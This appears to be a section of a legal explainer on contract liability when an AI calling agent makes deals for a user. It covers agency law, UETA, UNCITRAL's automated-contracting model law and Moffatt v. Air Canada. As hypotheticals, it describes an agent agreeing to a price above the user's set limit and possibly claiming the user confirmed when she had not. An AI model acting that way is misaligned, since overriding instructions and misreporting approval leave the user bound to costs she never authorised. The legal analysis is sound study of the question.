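Under the Restatement, agency is a relationship between two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. An official comment excludes computer programs, treating them as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in a way that neither the designer nor the user anticipated. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws for countries to adopt, likewise describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting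 (2025).

If the agent is a tool, its words count as Anna's own, as if she had placed an order on a website. The $350 limit is then only a setting on her tool, and it doesn't matter whether she authorized $365. To escape the deal, she needs a rule that would also help someone who misspoke on the phone, such as the law of mistake.

Some scholars, including Samir Chopra and Laurence White in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), would apply agency law to programs anyway. A user's obligations would then depend on the authority she had given the program or appeared to have given it. This approach has some appeal for an agent that generates its own wording and can depart from its instructions. It also lets a court consider what the garage could reasonably have believed.

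*Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, points out that an AI tool is not a legal person and can't be liable as a rogue human agent could. If the program had no authority, a garage that ordered parts in good faith would have nobody to claim from, except perhaps the provider. That seems unfair, because Anna, not the garage, chose to use the program.

The legal position can also depend on who makes the call. A human contractor, like those Meta tested for Muse, can legally be an agent, so the rules for Ben might apply to one booking and the rules for tools to the next if an AI makes that call.

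### The US law on electronic agents

The main US text on contracts made by machines is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. According to Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act uses "electronic agent" to mean a program that someone uses to start an action or respond without a person reviewing it. Despite the name, its drafters considered such a program a tool.

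Under Section 14, an electronic agent and an individual can form a contract, including when the individual acts for someone else, as the receptionist does for the garage. Massachusetts has enacted this rule (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). The drafters explained that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. Anna therefore can't avoid the contract merely because no human on her side agreed to $365.

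The Act's coverage of phone calls is less certain, because its drafters mainly had websites and companies' ordering computers in mind. The Act applies to electronic records and signatures, and a record has to be stored somewhere other than in people's memories. Voicemail and audio recordings count, so a recorded garage call produces an electronic record, but a call that nobody recorded or transcribed may not.

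Both sides must also have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer this from their conduct. A receptionist who hears that the caller is an AI and continues the call has arguably agreed. If she thinks she is speaking to a person, she has agreed to use a telephone, but a court could reasonably doubt that this includes dealing with a program. Disclosure may therefore also help a user who later wants to enforce her booking under section 14.

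Anna's position may not depend much on this. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws emphasized that the Act is not a general law of contract. The Act removes the objection that a machine took part and leaves most other questions to existing law. If section 14 doesn't cover the call, a court can still apply the ordinary rules on oral contracts and treat the agent as a tool.

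The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts involving electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound," so it doesn't settle the dispute over Anna's $365. New York's statute doesn't mention electronic agents, and Proskauer thinks the law there may be less settled.

The drafters anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously, and suggested in a comment that courts could then interpret "electronic agent" to reflect that. A court that wanted to give more weight to what the user had authorized could cite that comment.

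### The UN model law and unexpected results

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. The model law has legal force only where a legislature enacts it. The Commonwealth's own model law on digital trade aims to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's model law and other recent UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

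The model law expressly covers systems whose output can vary even when the input is the same, which describes most language models. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an action the system takes counts as the action of the person who uses it for that purpose. That person can't disown the action merely because the result was unexpected.

With a calling service, it may be unclear who that person is. UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. In the garage call, Anna chose the errand, set the price limit and gets the new brakes, so the action would probably be attributed to her even though a company runs the software. If she had only told an assistant to get the car fixed and it had chosen the garage and the price, she would have had less control but would still have benefited.

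The model law may suit phone calls better than the US Act does. It applies to "data messages", which include information that a system generates or sends electronically, whether or not anyone stores it. An agent's synthesized speech seems to fit that definition even on an unrecorded call.

Article 8 covers unexpected actions. It is optional, because some legal systems may already have adequate rules. Where it applies, the garage can't rely on the agent's acceptance if Anna could not reasonably have expected it and the garage knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

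The article would rarely help Anna with a small overrun. The test of what she could have expected is objective, and it can include what she had learned about the system. If the service warned her that its agent sometimes exceeds price limits, she would have difficulty arguing that an extra $15 was unforeseeable. During the drafting, participants described unexpected actions as ones that would have led the user to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. A $2,000 engine repair agreed to during a call about brakes would be much more likely to qualify.

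### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on an AI system's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page stating that they could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

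The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

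Lawyers have been cautious about how much the decision settles. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. In a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

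The roles are also reversed in the garage call. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own site to inform customers, and a customer relied on it, whereas in the garage call the business relies on what the customer's AI says. The airline owed a duty of care because of its relationship with a consumer, and it could correct its chatbot. A consumer who uses Muse or Call for Me can do much less to test or correct the software, so a court might expect less care from her.

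The claim was also about false information, while the garage wants payment under an agreement. The garage could make a similar claim if the agent wrongly told it that Anna had approved the price, but it would have to show that Anna had been careless. The decision would help Anna more if the garage's own AI receptionist had quoted $320 and left out the disposal fee.

### If the agent announces its limit

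The outcome of the garage call may depend on what the agent said before it accepted the $365. The table compares three ways the agent could have opened the call. The results are predictions from the general rules, since none of the texts discussed here decides this exact case.

| What the agent said first | If agency law applied | If the agent is a tool, under US contract law | Article 8 of the UN model law, where enacted |
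|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a limit | Anna probably has to pay, if she appeared to put the agent in charge | Anna probably has to pay | No help, because the garage could not have known |
| "I can't agree to more than $350" | Anna probably doesn't have to pay, unless she ratifies | Uncertain | Helps only if she could not have expected the overrun |
| "Any price needs her confirmation" | No deal until she confirms | No deal until she confirms | Rarely needed, since there is no deal yet |

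When the agent doesn't mention a limit, the theories mostly agree that Anna is bound, because the garage offered a plausible price and the agent said yes. She has a slightly better defense under agency law, where she could argue that nothing she had done led the garage to trust the agent. The same reasoning applies to the restaurant's no-show charge of $25 a head. If the host mentions the charge and the agent books the table, the user has probably accepted it, although US courts can refuse to enforce a charge that works as a penalty.

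The theories differ most when the agent announces the $350 limit and then exceeds it. If Ben had done this, the garage would have known that he lacked authority, and he couldn't extend his authority by changing his mind. If the agent is a tool, both statements are Anna's. A customer who says she won't pay more than $350 can still decide to pay $365, so the garage could argue that she did. Anna could reply that the garage should have recognized a malfunction, but a $15 increase looks more like an ordinary concession. Her argument would be much stronger if the agent had agreed to $2,000.

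A statement that any price needs confirmation protects her better, because it affects whether the agent has accepted anything. Under US contract law, someone who makes clear that she still has to approve the deal has not yet agreed to it. If the garage orders parts before hearing from her, it takes the risk that she will refuse.

The protection disappears if the agent later claims that Anna has confirmed when she hasn't. If the agent is treated as her tool, its claim counts as her confirmation. A garage that wants certainty and a user who wants protection should both prefer a confirmation that the agent can't send, such as a text from the user's own phone or a payment link that only she can open.

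### Writing, mistakes and recordings

Some contracts are not enforceable without a written record. In most US states these include sales of land, sales of goods for $500 or more, and agreements that can't be completed within a year. A brake repair is mainly a service, so an oral agreement is usually enough, though some states have special rules for garages. California, for example, generally requires a written estimate and the customer's authorization before a garage charges for work.

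If the agent instead agreed by phone to buy a $2,000 used car, the seller would normally need a signed record to enforce the sale. A recording of the call might be enough. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic record can replace a written one, and a voice on an answering machine can be a signature if the speaker intended to sign. The Act also treats an electronic agent's actions as those of the person using it. But a court would have to find that a casual "yes, she'll take it" was intended as a signature, and that both sides had agreed to deal electronically.

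Mistake is the most likely defense for a user whose agent misheard something. In the United States, if only one party was mistaken, she can generally cancel the contract if the mistake was important, she did not bear the risk of it, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be grossly unfair. If an agent hears "$45" as "$25", the $20 difference is probably too small to count as important, and the garage had no reason to notice the mistake unless the agent read back the wrong total.

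When two programs make a contract, a court may have to ask whether the people behind them knew of a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to cancel cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority considered what the programmer had known when he wrote the software. That software followed fixed rules, so the approach may not suit a language model. The garage call is easier in one respect, because a court can ask what the receptionist knew.

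The US Act has a rule for individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. On the garage call, this would protect the garage, most clearly if the owner answers the phone himself. If he says "$265" when he means $365 and the agent gives him no chance to correct it, he may be able to cancel, provided he tells Anna promptly and hasn't benefited from the deal. The rule does not apply if the agent reads the price back and asks him to confirm it. Reading the price back can therefore protect the user's bargain as well as catch errors, though that protection depends on the Act covering the call.

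In any of these disputes, the recording may be the best evidence of what the two sides agreed. The Act prevents a court from rejecting it merely because it is electronic, but whoever produces it must still show that it is genuine. A recording made without the consent that state law requires may be inadmissible. A recording can also hurt the user, since the agent's "no problem" in reply to the $45 fee is good evidence for the garage.

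Moffatt's case shows the value of keeping a record. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal. A user of a calling agent should keep the brief and the call audio. The garage never saw the brief's $350 limit, so the brief may not help against the garage, but it shows the provider that its agent broke an instruction.

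### Whether the provider has to pay

If Anna has to pay the garage, she may want the agent's provider to cover the extra $15. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law, and Proskauer expects a US court to look mainly to the provider's terms of service. The terms for early AI devices that acted for their users generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did, and some also tried to make the user cover claims against the company. Under similar terms, a calling service's user would bear most of the risk even when the agent ignored her instructions.

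Such terms are not always enforceable. Proskauer notes that a US court may refuse to enforce terms that a website hid from its users or that are grossly unfair. In the European Union, unfair terms in consumer contracts do not bind the consumer. In the United Kingdom, a company that provides a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't exclude that duty in its terms. A user there would still have to prove that the company had been careless, and showing that the agent occasionally broke a limit might not be enough.

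A lawsuit over $15 isn't worth bringing under any of these laws. For small overruns, a promise from the provider would help the user more, such as a refund of any amount the agent agreed to above a stated limit. The provider has the brief and often the recording, so it could check most claims in a few minutes. Having to pay refunds would also give it a financial reason to make its agent keep to the limit.
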